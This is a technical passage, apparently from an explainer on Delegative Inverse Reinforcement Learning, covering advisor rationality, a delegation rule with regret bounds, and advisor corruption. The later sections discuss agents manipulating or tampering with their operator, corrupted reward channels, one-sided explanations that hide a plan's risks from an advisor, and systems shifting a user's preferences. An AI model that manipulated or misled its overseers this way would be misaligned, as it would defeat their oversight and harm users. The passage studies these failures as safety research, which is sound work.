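One reader, the DeepMind research scientist Tom Everitt, objected that an imperfect advisor must sometimes enter a trap. The objection applies to any soft maximiser, an advisor who takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes.

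Kosoy replied that the probability of a trap goes to 0 as the horizon grows, and β-rationality makes it fall very fast. With β = t^(3/4), an advisor takes a fatal action with probability at most about 2 in 10¹⁴ per round at a horizon of 100, and at most e^(−1,000) at a horizon of 10,000. If the agent delegated t times, the total risk would be at most t times the per-round risk, and it would still shrink to 0 as t grows.

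Everitt also asked whether an agent that saw any chance of an infinitely bad outcome would always prefer to ask the advisor. In DIRL, utility always lies between 0 and 1, so no outcome is infinitely bad and the agent can accept a small enough risk of a trap.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it requires a lot of the advisor. A human operator might press the fatal button by accident once in a million rounds, however much is at stake. If the trap means losing everything, this operator can be β-rational only for β up to about 14, because e^(−14) is roughly one in a million. The function t^(2/3) passes 14 at a horizon of only about 50 rounds. The theorem therefore does not cover an operator with a fixed rate of fatal slips, even a very low one.

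If the advisor meets the condition, the expected loss in a delegated round is at most |A|/(eβ), where |A| is the number of actions. Let L(a) = V − Q(a) be the loss from action a. The advisor's expected loss is the sum of α(a)L(a) over all actions. Since max α is at most 1, β-rationality implies α(a) ≤ e^(−βL(a)), so each action contributes at most L(a)e^(−βL(a)), which is never more than 1/(eβ).

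The expression Le^(−βL) is small when the loss L is small, and also when L is large, because the advisor then rarely takes the action. Its derivative with respect to L is (1 − βL)e^(−βL), which is 0 at L = 1/β, so its maximum is 1/(eβ). Adding up |A| such terms gives the bound. Errors with an intermediate loss contribute the most because the loss is large enough to matter but too small for the advisor to avoid them reliably.

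In the example with three actions, the bound on the loss per delegation is about 0.000035, or 35 rounds' worth of reward. The actual loss is about half a round's worth, because the useless action loses far less than 1/β and the fatal one is too rare to matter. Over 40,000 delegations, the bound adds up to 1.4, which is uninformative because utility can't exceed 1. The bound becomes useful at longer horizons. With the same rule for β and the same confidence in the result, an agent with a horizon of a trillion needs 40 million delegations, and the bound on their total loss is about 0.04.

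### What the agent can leave unlearned

A well-known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for a Boltzmann-rational agent in an MDP, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a combination of two kinds of change.

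Two kinds of change to a reward function don't affect which policies are better than others in a given environment. The first moves reward between the outcomes of an action without changing the average, such as giving 0.5 for certain instead of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The second, called potential shaping, assigns each state a number and adds to every reward the discounted number of the next state minus the number of the current one. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends only on the starting state.

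A perfect advisor reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour generally doesn't determine how suboptimal policies rank, though knowing all the optimal actions in each state is enough to act optimally. They also consider a learner that wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality. With unlimited data, it still infers a reward function with the correct optimal policies if the person it observes sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often.

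*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) finds a similar gap when the person being observed is still learning, like someone discovering which films they enjoy. If the person's average regret goes to 0, an observer who always predicts the person's previous choice will do nearly as well as the person, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function. If the person's choices instead approach a Boltzmann-rational policy, how often they choose each option also shows how much better one option is than another, so the observer can estimate the rewards.

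These gaps become dangerous if the agent uses an inferred reward function in a different setting. Skalse and Abate prove that if the environment's transition probabilities change even slightly, some of the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour are as far apart as their measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, in any environment where actions affect the next state. DIRL avoids the problem because its definition of β-rationality uses V and Q for the agent's own environment and horizon. An advisor who plans carefully for the next year may therefore not be β-rational for an agent with a horizon of a century.

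Within one environment and horizon, the agent can ignore any difference between reward functions that the advisor's behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose action 2 in Kosoy's example gives a reward of 1 in one universe and 0.6 in another, and the advisor behaves identically in both. The agent can never find out which universe it is in. But the advisor's most likely action must be optimal in both, so the agent loses nothing by taking it.

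If no single action is optimal under every hypothesis that the agent still considers possible, the advisor can't have the same choice probabilities under all of them, so the advisor's next choice gives the agent some information about which hypothesis is true.

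## When the agent delegates, and why it loses little

An agent with a β-rational advisor has to decide in each round whether to act or delegate. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an explicit rule for this in Lemma A, and proves that an agent using the rule learns any finite list of universes. Under the rule, the agent compares the loss it expects from its best action with a threshold that depends on the horizon t and on β.

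### The rule

The agent has N hypotheses. Each one specifies an environment, a reward function and the behaviour of an advisor who is strictly β-rational in that universe. The horizon must be greater than N³. The agent then follows these steps:

1. Before the first round, give every hypothesis the probability 1/N.
2. For each action a, compute the expected loss, which is the average of V − Q(a) over the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.
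3. If the smallest expected loss is below ε = 1/(β t^(1/3)), take that action. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. After a delegation, this includes updating on the advisor's choice.
5. Drop every hypothesis whose probability is t^(−1/3) or less, rescale the others so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

The condition t > N³ puts the starting probability 1/N above the cutoff in step 5. It also means the agent never drops every hypothesis, because the most probable of N hypotheses always has probability at least 1/N. If the agent sees something that every remaining hypothesis rules out, it goes back to equal probabilities. Kosoy calls this choice arbitrary, and the proof does not depend on it.

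An agent using this rule never experiments on its own. Q(a) is calculated as if the agent will know which universe it is in by the next round and play optimally from then on, so it doesn't include the value of anything the action might reveal. The agent may still learn from what it happens to see, but it delegates to the advisor when it is too unsure to act.

The rule would take a lot of computation to run, since the agent needs a posterior and the optimal values under every hypothesis. Plaut and colleagues object that the posterior in Kosoy's 2019 algorithm is intractable to compute without strong assumptions, such as a finite number of hypotheses, and the same objection applies here. Lemma A shows what an agent could achieve with unlimited computing power.

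### Three buttons and six universes

Kosoy's example with a fatal, a useless and a good action illustrates the rule. Suppose the agent can press a red, a green or a blue button, with one hypothesis for each of the six ways to assign these roles to the buttons. The horizon is again a million rounds, and β = t^(3/4), or about 31,600. Under every hypothesis, the advisor errs as often as β-rationality permits, and the agent learns nothing from the environment unless it enters the trap.

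With these numbers, the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls to 1%. One round's reward is a millionth of the total, and ε is about 0.32 millionths, so the agent acts on its own only if it expects to lose less than about a third of one round's reward.

At the start, each button has a one in three chance of being fatal. Pressing any of them has an expected loss of about 1/3, which is a million times ε, so the agent delegates. Say the advisor presses red. If red were fatal, the probability of this would have been below 10^(−13,000), so the agent drops the two hypotheses in which red is fatal. Red is now safe, but it has about a 49% chance of being useless, so pressing it has an expected loss of 0.49 of a round's reward, which is still too much. The other buttons each have about a 50% chance of being fatal.

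The agent keeps delegating, and the advisor soon presses green as well. Blue must then be the fatal button, so either red is good and green is useless, or the reverse. Each further press of red raises the odds that red is the good button by about 3.2%, and each press of green lowers them by the same factor. The agent stops delegating when the probability that the button pressed more often is useless falls below 0.32, which happens once the advisor has pressed it 25 more times than the other.

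The advisor presses the good button in 50.8% of rounds, so this takes about 590 delegations on average. From then on, the agent presses the leading button in every round. But there is a 31% chance that this button is the useless one, in which case the agent gets almost no reward.

The rule does better at longer horizons, though the improvement is slow:

| Horizon | Lead needed before the agent acts | Average number of delegations | Chance of settling on the useless button |
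|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 25 | about 590 | 31% |
| 10¹² | 2,198 | about 3.5 million | 10% |

At a horizon of 10²⁴, the chance of settling on the useless button would be about 1%. Kosoy chose the thresholds to make a general proof work, and they are far from the best ones for this example.

All the delegations come at the beginning here because the example has only one state besides the trap, as Kosoy points out. In a richer environment, the agent may act alone for a long time, reach an unfamiliar situation and start delegating again.

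### Why the advisor's choice is informative

The proof has to show that the agent can't keep delegating forever without learning. Kosoy derives this from the reason the agent delegates, which is that every action has an expected loss of at least ε. In that case, no single action is optimal under all the hypotheses, so by β-rationality their predictions about the advisor must differ.

An action's relative probability is the probability that the advisor takes it divided by the probability of the advisor's most likely action. It is 1 for the most likely action, and β-rationality limits it to at most e^(−βL) for an action that loses L.

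For any action a, we now average e^(−βL) over the hypotheses, where L is the loss of a under each. Because the agent is delegating, the average of L is at least ε. If it is larger, we can scale all the losses down until it equals ε, which only raises the average of e^(−βL). Every remaining hypothesis has a probability above t^(−1/3), which equals βε. No L can then exceed 1/β, because that hypothesis alone would push the average of L above ε.

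So βL lies between 0 and 1 under every hypothesis. In this range, the curve e^(−x) lies on or below the straight line 1 − (1 − 1/e)x, which joins its two end points. Averaging over the hypotheses gives

average of e^(−βL) ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/e) t^(−1/3).

At a horizon of a million, the right-hand side is about 0.994. Suppose that only two hypotheses are left in the button example and that they are equally likely. Red has a relative probability of 1 if it is the good button and 0.969 if it is useless, so its average is 0.984, and green has the same average. If the advisor behaved identically under both hypotheses, it would favour the same button under both, and that button's average would be 1.

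The remaining steps turn this gap into an amount of information. Let ᾱ(a) be the agent's probability that the advisor chooses a, averaged over the hypotheses. Dividing ᾱ by its largest value gives numbers whose maximum is 1, but the averages of the separate relative probabilities are all at least (1 − 1/e) t^(−1/3) below 1. The advisor's probabilities under the separate hypotheses must therefore differ from ᾱ. The absolute differences, summed over all actions, are on average at least the gap divided by 2|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

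Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the expected information is at least half the square of this sum. A delegation therefore yields at least

(1 − 1/e)² / (8|A|²) · t^(−2/3) nats.

A small difference in the advisor's probabilities gives information proportional to the square of that difference, so a difference of t^(−1/3) yields only about t^(−2/3) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This squaring affects the final result.

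With three actions and a horizon of a million, the minimum is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per delegation. An agent choosing between two equally likely buttons gets about 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ nats, or 225 times as much.

This argument is the reason for dropping improbable hypotheses. An agent that kept them all might delegate because of a trap it considered almost impossible, and it can learn very little from doing so. Suppose the horizon is a trillion and β = t^(3/4), so that ε is 10⁻¹³. If the agent assigns a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹³ to an action being fatal, that is enough to make the expected loss too high for the agent to take it. If the advisor takes the action half the time when it is safe and never when it is fatal, the expected information from one delegation is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ nats, roughly 1/400 of the minimum the proof requires.

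### A limit on the number of delegations

Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty. It is ln N for N equally likely hypotheses and 0 when the agent is certain. The information from a delegation is the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall. Entropy starts at ln N and can't go below 0, so dividing ln N by the minimum information per delegation limits the expected number of delegations to

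8|A|² ln N / (1 − 1/e)² · t^(2/3).

For three actions and six hypotheses, this limit is about 323 · t^(2/3) delegations over the agent's whole infinite lifetime, not just the first t rounds. It is lower than t only when t is above about 3.4 × 10⁷. When t is a million, the limit is 3.2 million delegations, so it does not guarantee that the agent will act for itself even once in the first million rounds.

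This worst-case bound is a poor estimate of how often the agent will delegate in practice. In the three-button example, the average number of delegations is about 590, less than a five-thousandth of the bound. The bound covers the case where every delegation yields the minimum information and the agent needs to remove all its uncertainty. The agent in the example gets far more information from each delegation, and it stops delegating while still quite unsure which button is good.

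The number of hypotheses has little effect on the bound, because only its logarithm appears in the formula. Going from six hypotheses to a million raises the bound by a factor of less than eight, although the horizon must then exceed 10¹⁸. The proof also works for unequal starting probabilities if they are all above the cutoff. The entropy of the prior then replaces ln N, so the bound is smaller for an agent that starts with good information.

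Other research on learning also uses initial uncertainty as a budget. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) studies a learner that draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. If the learner sees after each round how every action would have turned out, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(HT/2), where H is the entropy of its initial beliefs about which action is best. With three actions equally likely to be best and a million rounds, this bound is about 741. If the learner starts out 98% sure of one action and gives 1% to each of the other two, the bound is about 237. A DIRL agent may learn nothing about its reward when it acts alone, so its budget limits only the number of delegations, and the proof has to bound the losses separately.

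### When the agent drops the true hypothesis

The entropy argument has a gap. It assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct given what it has seen, but step 5 of the rule can drop the true hypothesis. The agent would then choose among false hypotheses, and its uncertainty could rise again or never run out.

Kosoy's proof closes the gap by comparing the agent with an imaginary one. The imaginary agent uses the same rule, except that when the true hypothesis falls to the cutoff, it learns the truth and stays certain of it from then on. Nobody could build this agent, because its behaviour depends on which universe is real.

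The imaginary agent's probabilities are always correct. If it drops some hypotheses and hears nothing, it learns that the truth is among those that remain, so it rescales their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. If it receives a revelation, its entropy falls to 0. Dropping hypotheses therefore never increases its expected entropy, so the limit on the number of delegations applies to it.

The real agent behaves exactly like the imaginary one until it drops the true hypothesis. When it drops a hypothesis, the probability that this hypothesis is true is at most t^(−1/3). The agent can drop at most N − 1 hypotheses before only one is left, so the probability of ever dropping the true one is at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3). With six hypotheses, this bound is 5% at a horizon of a million and 0.05% at a horizon of a trillion.

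If the real agent drops the true hypothesis, the proof guarantees nothing about how often it delegates or what it does. But because utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1, so this possibility adds at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3) to its expected regret.

Kosoy uses the same device in the 2019 algorithm, which also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a cutoff that depends on the horizon.

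### Adding up the losses

To bound the regret, Kosoy first expresses it exactly as an expected weighted sum of losses, one for each round. The loss in round n is V − Q, and its weight is e^(−n/t).

This follows from the definition of Q as the reward from the current round plus the discounted value of the next situation. In the sum of the weighted losses, the value of each later situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel on average. This leaves the value at the start minus the agent's expected utility, which is the regret.

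Both kinds of failure add about the same amount to the sum. Suppose a reward of 1 per round is available. An agent that enters a trap in the first round loses 1 in that round and nothing afterwards, because there is no value left to lose. If the agent instead refuses a good action and gets nothing, it loses only 1/t in each round, but the weights add up to about t, so it also loses about 1 in total.

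An agent following Lemma A's rule can lose value in three ways:

- **By acting alone.** Its expected loss is below ε in each such round, and the weights add up to at most 1 + t. The total is at most (1 + t)ε, or about t^(2/3)/β.
- **By delegating.** The advisor's expected loss is at most |A|/(eβ) per delegation. Multiplying this by the limit on the number of delegations gives 8|A|³ ln N / (e(1 − 1/e)²) · t^(2/3)/β.
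- **By dropping the truth.** This adds at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3).

The agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is therefore at most

[1/t + 1 + 8|A|³ ln N / (e(1 − 1/e)²)] · t^(2/3)/β + (N − 1)/t^(1/3).

If β grows faster than t^(2/3), the whole expression goes to 0 as t grows. Regret is never negative, so the regret in any single universe is at most N times the average and also goes to 0, which proves Lemma A.

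For three actions and six hypotheses, the bound is about 357 · t^(2/3)/β + 5/t^(1/3), which is informative only if it is below 1. This requires a horizon of more than about 4 × 10³⁰ rounds if β = t^(3/4), but only about 48 million if β = t, as for the softmax advisor described earlier.

Almost all the looseness in the regret bound comes from the term for delegating. In the example at a horizon of a million, t^(2/3)/β is 0.316, and the agent's actual regret is about 0.31, nearly all of it from acting alone on the wrong button. The proof bounds the regret from delegating at about 113, but the actual figure is about 0.0003, because the agent delegates 590 times and loses half a round's reward each time.

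The same calculation applies if each delegation also carries a penalty, for example because the advisor's time is valuable. A penalty equal to one round's reward reduces the agent's utility by 1/t. Over 323 · t^(2/3) delegations, the penalties add up to at most 323/t^(1/3), which still goes to 0 as t grows. If each penalty were instead a fixed share of the total utility, even a few delegations would reduce utility by more than the theorem allows.

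### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Both of the rule's thresholds contain t^(1/3). A summary in the comments on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains this choice by replacing the 3 with an unknown x. The agent then acts if its expected loss is below 1/(β t^(1/x)), and we can lower the cutoff for dropping hypotheses to t^(−1/x) to match.

Over about t rounds, the agent then loses at most t^(1 − 1/x)/β by acting alone. Each delegation yields information of order t^(−2/x), so the agent delegates at most about t^(2/x) times and loses t^(2/x)/β by doing so. The table leaves out constant factors.

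| x | Loss from acting alone | Number of delegations | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | t^(1/2)/β | t | t/β |
| 3 | t^(2/3)/β | t^(2/3) | t^(2/3)/β |
| 4 | t^(3/4)/β | t^(1/2) | t^(1/2)/β |

With x = 2, the agent is so careful that it may delegate for the whole horizon. With x = 4, it delegates less but makes worse decisions on its own. The larger of the two losses is smallest when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Both losses are then of order t^(2/3)/β, so they vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

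The same exponent appears in partial monitoring, the study of repeated games in which a learner doesn't always see how much it lost. Some of these games have a revealing action, which gives the learner the information it needs but adds to its loss. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) notes that the minimax regret of such games, the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee, generally grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds.

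A rough calculation shows why. A learner that plays the revealing action m times loses about m reward, and its estimates are then off by about 1/√m. If it relies on those estimates for the rest of the T rounds, it loses about T/√m more. The two losses are equal when m = T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the learner should play the revealing action about 10,000 times. It loses about 10,000 by doing so and about another 10,000 from errors of about 0.01 per round.

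For a DIRL agent, delegating serves as the revealing action. If β = t, each delegation loses at most a fixed number of rounds' worth of reward, and total regret is of order t^(2/3) rounds' worth.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) connects such exponents to the generalised information ratio, which is the learner's estimated regret in a round, raised to a power κ and divided by the information the round yields. When this ratio is the natural one to bound in a game, the minimax regret over n rounds is of order n^((κ−1)/κ), which is n^(1/2) for κ = 2 and n^(2/3) for κ = 3.

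Asking for help fits κ = 3. Suppose the learner's best guess loses δ per round, while asking loses 1 and yields information of order δ². If the learner asks with probability δ, it loses about 2δ per round and gains information of order δ³, so the information is proportional to the cube of the loss.

In the games with a revealing action, no algorithm can improve on the exponent 2/3 in the worst case. Kosoy proves only an upper bound for DIRL, so another agent might succeed with a less careful advisor, as is possible in the button example.

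### From a finite list to a Bayes-optimal agent

Lemma A covers finite lists of universes. Proposition 2 extends the result to the countable lists in Kosoy's theorem, since a countable class is learnable if all its finite parts are. In effect, the agent applies the rule to more of the list when its horizon is longer. The condition t > N³ limits it to fewer than 100 universes at a horizon of a million, and to fewer than 10,000 at a horizon of a trillion.

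Proposition 1 then extends the result to Bayes-optimal agents. The agent's regret goes to 0 in every universe on the list if the advisors are strictly β-rational, β/t^(2/3) grows without limit, and the agent's prior gives each universe and its advisor a positive probability. This is Kosoy's main theorem for advisors who are always reliable.

A Bayes-optimal agent has no fixed thresholds and never drops a hypothesis, and it can do much better than the rule from Lemma A. With the three buttons and a horizon of a million, that rule loses about 0.31. Delegating 40,000 times and then choosing loses about 0.02, so a Bayes-optimal agent with equal starting probabilities loses no more than that.

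The theorem therefore excludes both lasting refusals and traps for Bayes-optimal agents with long horizons. Lemma A's rule makes the mechanism easier to see.

An agent using the rule never takes an action by itself if some remaining hypothesis implies that the action loses more than 1/β. Every remaining hypothesis has a probability above t^(−1/3), so that one alone would raise the expected loss above 1/(β t^(1/3)), which is ε. A trap loses a fixed share of the total, which is more than 1/β when the horizon is long enough. With such a horizon, the agent can enter a trap only if it has dropped the true hypothesis or the advisor enters the trap during a delegation. Both probabilities go to 0 as the horizon grows.

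A refusal loses much less in any one round. If the agent keeps avoiding an action that would raise its reward by c in every round, it loses c/t per round. If the action is good with probability p, the expected loss is pc/t. The agent can keep avoiding the action only if this loss is below ε, so pc must be below t^(2/3)/β. The condition on β makes this limit shrink to 0, so for any fixed p and c, the agent must stop refusing and delegate if its horizon is long enough.

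In the earlier example of Bayesian paranoia, the agent kept to a familiar action worth 0.5 because the new one had a 60% chance of being a trap, and its expected regret was 0.2. Suppose the same agent, starting from the same probabilities, now has an advisor with β = t, a horizon of a million and the rule from Lemma A.

The new action has an expected loss of 0.3, and the familiar one has an expected loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 20 times ε, so the agent delegates. An advisor who errs as often as permitted has a 62% chance of taking the new action in each round if it is good, but practically never takes it if it is a trap.

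As soon as the advisor takes the new action, the agent drops the hypothesis that the action is a trap and takes it in every later round. If the advisor chooses the familiar action four times in a row, the probability that the new one is good falls from 40% to about 1.3%, and the agent returns to the familiar action permanently. This is a mistake only if the new action is good, in which case the advisor had about a 2% chance of avoiding it all four times. The agent's expected regret falls from 0.2 to about 0.004.

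## Advisors who are manipulated, disabled or replaced

Lemma A assumes that the advisor stays reliable forever. In practice, the agent might persuade the advisor of something false, damage the channel that carries the advisor's choices, or let someone else take over the controls. Kosoy calls all these events corruption, because the advisor's choices are no longer evidence about the true reward.

### Why an agent might tamper with its teacher

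*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother leads to a higher reward. The child learns nothing from her answer but ends up with the easier goal.

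If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, it makes no difference which parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable, because the right reward function depends only on which environment the learner is in, and the learner's actions can at most reveal it. A process can be influenceable even if the learner can't change the probability of each goal. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can secretly swap the goals "white wins" and "black wins" before the toss. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because its goal is then to lose, which is much easier than winning.

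DIRL is uninfluenceable in this sense. Each hypothesis contains a fixed reward function, so manipulating the advisor can't change what the agent ought to achieve. But the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion if it mistakes a corrupted advisor's advice for honest advice.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, gives an example of an agent that infers its reward from a human's actions but may misperceive them. The agent can be in one of two states. Under the first hypothesis, the human prefers the first state, but the agent misperceives the human's actions whenever it is in the second. Under the second hypothesis, the human prefers the second state and the agent perceives the actions correctly. Both hypotheses predict the same observations. An agent that considers the first hypothesis less likely moves to the second state and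 stays there, and if the first hypothesis is true, it has the maximum possible regret.

The example works because nothing the human does in the first state affects what happens next, so the only evidence comes from the corrupt state. Delegation would provide evidence from the first state too, because the advisor would have to act for the agent by either staying there or moving on, and an advisor who wanted to avoid corruption would stay. Kosoy's theorem relies on such advice, given before any corruption.

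### Corruption that the agent could avoid

The theorem covers corruption only if the agent can do well without it. Formally, corruption is a set of histories, and once a history is in the set, all its continuations are too. Kosoy calls such an event avoidable in a universe if there are a metapolicy π* and a time limit D(t) that meet three conditions:

1. The regret of π* goes to 0 as the horizon t grows.
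2. D(t) grows faster than t, so that D(t)/t increases without limit.
3. Under π*, the probability that the event happens within the first D(t) rounds goes to 0.

For example, D(t) could be t ln t, which is about 14 million rounds for a horizon of a million. Later rounds together carry only a millionth of the total weight, so corruption then hardly matters.

These conditions exclude universes where the agent can reach high rewards only by deceiving its operator, and those where corruption occurs with some fixed probability whatever the agent does. If an operator's retirement counts as corruption, an agent with a very long horizon would need a succession of trustworthy operators who together count as one advisor, because no policy can delay retirement for several centuries.

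### A universe with a harsher penalty

Kosoy's proof replaces each universe υ with a harsher one, υ^C, which has the same environment and, until the advisor is corrupted, the same rewards. From then on, the reward in every round is a constant, equal to the lowest expected average reward that any policy could get from that point in υ.

Here the formula in Kosoy's definition mistakenly uses the highest value attainable under the reversed reward 1 − r, which is one minus the lowest value attainable under r. If the worst policy after corruption would earn 0, the formula as printed would give the agent a reward of 1 per round, making corruption the best possible outcome. The proof requires the lowest value itself, which also fits Kosoy's description of an agent that starts minimising utility.

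Before corruption, the advisor must be strictly β-rational (the limit on errors described earlier), with losses calculated in υ^C. Afterwards, the advisor may do anything. Suppose the horizon is a million and β is 31,600, as in the earlier examples, and that a reward of 1 per round is available but the worst policy gets 0. The advisor is then as unlikely to take an action that is sure to corrupt it as one that leads into a trap. Even an action with a 1% risk of corruption has a loss of at least 0.01, so the advisor takes it with probability at most about 10^(−137).

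The agent need not know which actions corrupt the advisor. Suppose it could send the operator a persuasive message but isn't sure whether the message is useful or manipulative. If the message is manipulative, sending it loses almost everything in υ^C, so an agent using Lemma A's rule delegates the decision to the operator. An operator who is averse enough to corruption practically never sends a manipulative message, so if the operator sends this one, the agent can conclude that it is safe. The agent therefore handles a corrupting action exactly as it handles a trap. This works only if the operator recognises manipulation before falling for it.

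Two propositions show that an agent that learns υ^C also learns υ. By Proposition A.6, no policy has a higher expected utility in υ^C than in υ. The rewards are identical until corruption. After corruption, υ^C gives the lowest expected utility that any policy could get in υ from that point, so the same policy does at least as well in υ.

Proposition A.7 uses the metapolicy π* from the definition of an avoidable event. The utility of π* is lower in υ^C than in υ by at most the probability of corruption before D(t) plus e^(−D(t)/t), the weight of all later rounds. Both terms go to 0, so π*, which is nearly optimal in υ, gets nearly the same utility in υ^C. The best attainable utilities in the two universes therefore converge.

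For example, suppose the best utility in υ is 0.90 and π* gets 0.89. If the probability of early corruption is 1% and the later rounds carry 0.1% of the weight, π* gets at least 0.879 in υ^C. An agent with a regret of 0.02 in υ^C then gets at least 0.859 there. By Proposition A.6, it also gets at least that much in υ, so its regret in υ is at most 0.041.

Lemma A doesn't apply directly, because it covers only advisors who are always reliable. But in υ^C, rewards don't depend on anyone's actions after corruption, so a corrupted advisor can't affect the agent's utility. The proof can therefore replace the real advisor with an imaginary one who is always reliable, apply Lemma A to υ^C, and carry the result over to υ.

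### What "avoidable" leaves open

A commenter on Kosoy's post pointed out that an event can count as avoidable even if it is certain to happen to the agent. In the commenter's example, a brick hits the agent in the face before round 3. The agent could have dodged it, and the blow does no lasting harm.

The commenter slightly misreads the definition by letting D(t) grow more slowly than t. Under the correct definition, a metapolicy that always gets hit fails condition 3. But the conclusion still holds. If dodging sacrifices almost nothing, a different metapolicy dodges and meets all three conditions, so the event is avoidable whether or not the agent in question ever dodges.

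A Bayes-optimal agent's regret goes to 0 in the real universe, where the only penalty for corruption is the reward actually lost. An agent that already knows its reward function might lose almost nothing if the advisor disappeared, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would prevent this, or even that it wouldn't cause it. If the operator's safety matters, the reward function has to include it. The agent constructed in the proof is more careful, because it learns υ^C and avoids any corruption after which a bad policy could do serious damage.

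Kosoy considers the condition on the advisor "much too strong" in general. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may know enough to notice it and continue without the advisor, and even an agent with only its prior usually does better than the worst possible policy. An advisor who realistically expected corruption to lose 0.05 of the total would still have to avoid it as if it might lose everything. The definition also treats corruption as all or nothing, but manipulation can be gradual.

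### Allowing for degrees of corruption

*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, from November 2017, uses the revealed losses described earlier instead of a separate corruption event. These must add up to at least the true losses under every policy.

An action that the advisor never takes has an infinite revealed loss. If every path to corruption includes such an action, the total revealed loss along each path is infinite, and the advisor can behave arbitrarily afterwards. Avoidability then follows from the definition, because a policy that always takes the advisor's favourite actions is nearly optimal and never takes an action with infinite loss.

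Partial corruption works like a debt that the advisor has to cover in advance. Suppose that after some event, the advisor's choices understate the loss of each action by up to δ. Over about t rounds, this can add up to roughly δt. The advisor still qualifies if the actions that led to the event had revealed losses that exceeded their true losses by at least this amount. (The printed inequality has a minus sign before Q where it needs a plus.)

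Suppose the horizon is a million rounds and δ is a hundredth of one round's reward, or 10⁻⁸. The understatement then adds up to 0.01, and the advisor may take the corrupting action at most about 10^(−137) times as often as its favourite action. An operator who slips once in a million times could cover a total understatement of only about 0.00044, or the reward from about 440 rounds. The required aversion is now proportional to the damage, but people could meet it only for very mild corruption.

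The proof changes little. The agent compares the threshold ε with the average revealed loss instead of the average true loss, and the regret bound gains one term for the vanishing shortfall.

### Shah's doubts

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised several doubts in 2019 about Kosoy's later work, in which the agent sees its reward. In that work, corrupt states can spoil the reward signal as well as the advice. Kosoy's remedy is similar to υ^C. She replaces each corrupt state in every hypothesis with an inescapable state whose reward is 0, so the agent learns to avoid corrupt states.

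Shah saw little progress in a guarantee that requires the agent never to explore any state where it could exploit a faulty reward. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which somebody has scrambled the operator's brain to produce high rewards. Shah agreed that it shouldn't, but objected that the agent must start with the right hypotheses about corruption and that the advisor may fail to recognise a danger. In Shah's example, an agent that wants paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips.

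Kosoy replied that a careful advisor wouldn't do anything complicated without understanding it, so the agent couldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the advisor could write down the reasoning behind a complicated plan in a diary before acting on it. The agent would then have to write explanations like those the advisor might have written. Kosoy conceded that this isn't enough protection against manipulation, because the agent could include every argument for a plan and none against it.

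Shah also asked whether delegation is only a more efficient way of having a person review every action. Kosoy largely agreed for the current version, provided that the review is conservative. A later version might instead limit how far the agent's policy can deviate from the advisor's. The theorem protects the agent from dangers that the advisor avoids, so the gadget is dangerous because the advisor would not think to avoid it.

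Shah also worried about the boundary between the agent and the world. The mathematics assumes that the agent affects its environment only through its actions and is affected only through its observations. But a real machine is part of the world, and something could alter its memory or program. Shah suggested that such events might count as traps if the advisor knows about them. Kosoy agreed, arguing that the boundary partly defines the agent, so an event that violates it destroys the agent, which is irreversible from the agent's point of view. Such events therefore fit the theory, but the advisor still has to recognise them in time.

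### When the operator's goals change

Manipulation can make a person's choices erratic, but it can also give the person new, consistent goals. In 2019, Kosoy proposed giving each state its own reward function, which assigns a value to every state. A different player then chooses the action in each state, though all the players may be the same person at different times. A learning method would aim for a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The agent might, for instance, ask on each visit to a state how the person now values one earlier state. Kosoy found this a more elegant model of corruption than a single scale from reliable to corrupt.

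*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a closely related model. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob initially values exposure to them at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has more than two rounds. A system that uses only Bob's initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one.

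In Kosoy's game, the original Bob would choose never to see the material, and the converted Bob would choose to go on seeing it. These choices form an equilibrium because each gets what he wants most. The equilibrium protects Bob from conversion but doesn't reverse a conversion that has already happened. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should optimise and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only optimal choice.

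### Checking the feedback or cutting its link to the action

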